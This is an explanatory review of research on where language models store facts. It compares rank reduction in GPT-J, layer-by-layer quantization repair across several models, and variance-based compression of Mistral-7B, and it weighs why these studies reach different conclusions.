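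"The Truth Is in There" studied GPT-J most closely, using CounterFact, a set of factual prompts such as one asking for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Reducing the rank of feed-forward matrices made the model worse in early layers but better from around layer 20 of 28, most clearly for the first of the two feed-forward matrices. The rank of attention matrices could be reduced heavily with little harm, but the gains were usually smaller. The best single reduction raised accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 percent without retraining, and combining reductions in several layers raised it to 29.2 percent.

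| Accuracy in percent | GPT-J, intact | GPT-J, reduced | Llama-2-7B, intact | Llama-2-7B, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| HotPotQA (questions with longer answers) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning (logic and reading) | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |

The near-doubling on CounterFact is thus unusual, and Llama-2-7B gained most on a test of logic. The benefit is not specific to facts.

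The intact GPT-J had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of" on the questions it got right only after the reduction. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak pieces of the matrix, the model gave either such words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as naming the wrong language. They suggest that the strong and weak pieces raise the scores of different answers, and that these effects partly cancel, leaving a common word with the highest score. A small example with invented scores shows how this could happen.

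| | French | German | "the" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Strong pieces add | 3 | −1 | 0 | |
| Weak pieces add | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | |
| Total, all pieces | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | "the" |
| Total, strong pieces only | 3 | −1 | 2 | French |
| Total, weak pieces only | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | German |

The explanation fits the outputs, but Sharma and colleagues leave open why training would build up such conflicting pieces and why they would be mainly in later layers.

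### What an improvement means for storage

LASER shows that an intact model's score, which ablation studies usually treat as a measure of its knowledge, can badly underestimate the facts it contains. GPT-J must already have contained the additional facts it gave after rank reduction, because rank reduction adds no information. Most of these facts appear rarely in its training data. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing, even when the model is intact.

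The improvement is also a reason to read a change in score as the net effect of a component's help and interference, rather than as a measure of the facts it stores. If a drop in score meant that a layer stored facts, a rise would have to mean that it stored their opposite. If a layer supplies the answers to ten questions and spoils the answers to ten others, removing it leaves the score unchanged, even though the layer contained ten facts.

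The pieces removed from GPT-J do not seem to have supplied many of its answers on CounterFact, since the model kept its correct answers as the researchers removed more. But the pieces did help the model predict its training data, where perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 without them.

LASER did harm when it reduced early matrices, but this does not show that early layers hold knowledge, because early damage also spreads through more layers. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where facts are. Their result on rare facts contrasts with that of Merullo and colleagues, who removed parts of late feed-forward matrices in another model and lost rare facts first. Sharma's team sorted the parts by strength, while Merullo's sorted them by how much the model's predictions depend on them across many texts, so two reductions of similar layers can have opposite effects on the same kind of knowledge.

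### Restoring precision one layer at a time

Quantization lets researchers run the experiment in reverse. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, first stored all weights of a model with 4 bits, then raised one layer at a time to 8 bits, at which the models performed almost normally. They measured

recovery = (score with the layer raised − 4-bit score) / (8-bit score − 4-bit score)

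Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 0.171 at 4 bits and 0.416 at 8 bits. Raising only layer 4 to 8 bits recovered about 40 percent of the difference, bringing the score to about 0.27. The experiment covered nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and the scores are averages over 22 tasks.

If researchers could locate the important layers by cheaper means, those methods should predict which layers are worth raising. Hu and Ramachandran tested three:

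- **Task circuits.** They measured how much quantization changed each task's pattern of activity across the attention heads. Tasks with larger changes did lose more accuracy (correlation 0.38), but the relation almost vanished (0.05) once they compared like models and like tasks.
- **Causal patching.** This method, a relative of causal tracing, pointed to the first and last layers. Raising both recovered at most 13 percent of the loss in six of the nine models. Only Mistral-7B benefited greatly, at 55.5 percent.
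- **Weight statistics.** The spread of a layer's weights identified the most useful layer in the Llama models but not in the Mistral or Qwen models. The size of the rounding error did no better. In Qwen3-8B, the three most useful layers accounted for only about 7 percent of it.

Hu and Ramachandran then raised several layers together, starting with the most useful. They had to raise about half the layers to recover most of the loss, so they call the damage diffuse.

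| Share of the loss recovered | Layers needed, on average | Layers needed if all counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 75% | 49% | 75% |
| 90% | 73% | 90% |

The damage was still far from even, since a fifth of the layers accounted for half of it (last column). Some of this unevenness may be due to chance, because the researchers ranked the layers and measured the recovery on the same questions. Qwen3-8B was the clear exception, because three of its 36 layers (2, 4 and 6) recovered essentially the whole loss.

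Under 4-bit rounding, adding finer scales was a better use of extra storage than protecting particular layers. All weights in a row of a matrix normally share one scale. Giving every group of 128 weights its own scale adds about 0.15 bits per weight. In Qwen3-8B this recovered 77 percent of the loss, while using the same number of bits to protect the most useful layers recovered 55 percent. The finer scales recovered more in all eight models that allowed the comparison, by 21 to 52 percentage points.

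Results on Qwen3-8B also show that a layer's importance depends on the state of the rest of the model. Raising its best layer recovered about 40 percent of the loss, but when Hu and Ramachandran measured the damage from single layers, the worst accounted for only 13 percent. If each layer made a fixed contribution to the damage, the two figures should be about the same.

### Layers 15 to 25 of Mistral-7B

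*Beyond Variance* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, January 2026) found a much clearer location for fact recall. The study compressed single layers of Mistral-7B, which has 32, and tested recall on LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test. The compression discarded the half of the directions in a layer's input vectors along which the vectors vary least, rather than rounding the weights. Recall fell most when the feed-forward sublayers of roughly layers 15 to 25 were compressed, with accuracy dropping from 54.1 percent to below 30 percent for some layers.

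Facts seem to depend on directions that vary little. When Shihab and colleagues compressed the whole model this way, accuracy fell from 54.2 to 32.1 percent on dates of birth and death, but only from 84.5 to 82.3 percent on a grammar test. Choosing directions partly by how strongly they affect the model's error kept accuracy on those dates at 48.5 percent. In the single-layer experiment, this method kept recall above 45 percent even in the most sensitive layers.

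Compressing the whole model by half left LAMA accuracy at 42.8 percent, which is unexpectedly higher than the result of compressing some individual layers alone. The paper also proposes a measure of which layers hold facts. In the main text, this measure is low in the earliest and last layers, but in the appendix it is high in layers 0 to 2 and 31. The general finding that middle and later layers are sensitive may hold, but the exact range is less certain.

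### Why the two studies disagree

Hu and Ramachandran found that the most valuable layer to restore was the last, layer 31, which recovered 51 percent of the loss by itself. Shihab and colleagues found that the most sensitive layers came well before it. Both teams tested Mistral-7B, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is the task. LAMA tests only facts, whereas just two of the 22 tasks in the quantization study belong to its factual group. A few layers could therefore matter greatly for recall and barely affect the average. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between tasks that an average would hide. When its weights were stored with 3 bits each, using a common method, Llama-3-8B kept 85 percent of its above-chance performance on common-sense tests but only 58 percent on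 knowledge tests and 60 percent on reasoning tests.

They also found that the same rounding errors disturbed GSM8K more than HellaSwag or ordinary text, because an error does harm only if the task produces vectors that point along it. But they summarised the result over all layers, so they did not show that the ranking of layers changes with the task.

The type of damage also differs, because rounding adds a small error to every weight, while Shihab and colleagues removed whole directions. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compared similar kinds of damage by rounding a model's internal vectors instead of its weights. Rounding that deleted many small values by turning them into zeros harmed the retrieval of information from the prompt far more than random noise of the same size did.

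Lastly, the two teams measured different things. Shihab and colleagues damaged one layer of an intact model, and Hu and Ramachandran repaired one layer of a damaged model. Zhou and colleagues describe how errors build up in the second case:

R(ℓ+1) ≈ G(ℓ) · R(ℓ) + Q(ℓ)

R is the error accumulated before a layer, relative to the normal signal. Q is the new error the layer adds, and G is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives. Raising a layer to 8 bits nearly removes Q but leaves the error from earlier layers. A layer that holds many facts might then recover little, because its input is still distorted. This could also be why the size of a layer's rounding error predicted the benefit of repairing that layer so poorly.

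The difference in tasks seems the most likely main cause, though nobody has isolated it. The simplest check would be to repeat the quantization experiment on Mistral-7B and score it on LAMA alone. If layers 15 to 25 then recovered the most, the two results would agree.

Even that would not prove that the facts are in those layers. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that rounding mostly removed rare facts. Their models lost a fact six to eight times as often when none of the other models knew it as when all of them did. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact, so rare facts seem fragile under almost any disturbance. A layer can be sensitive on a recall test simply because errors that start there disturb the final answer most.
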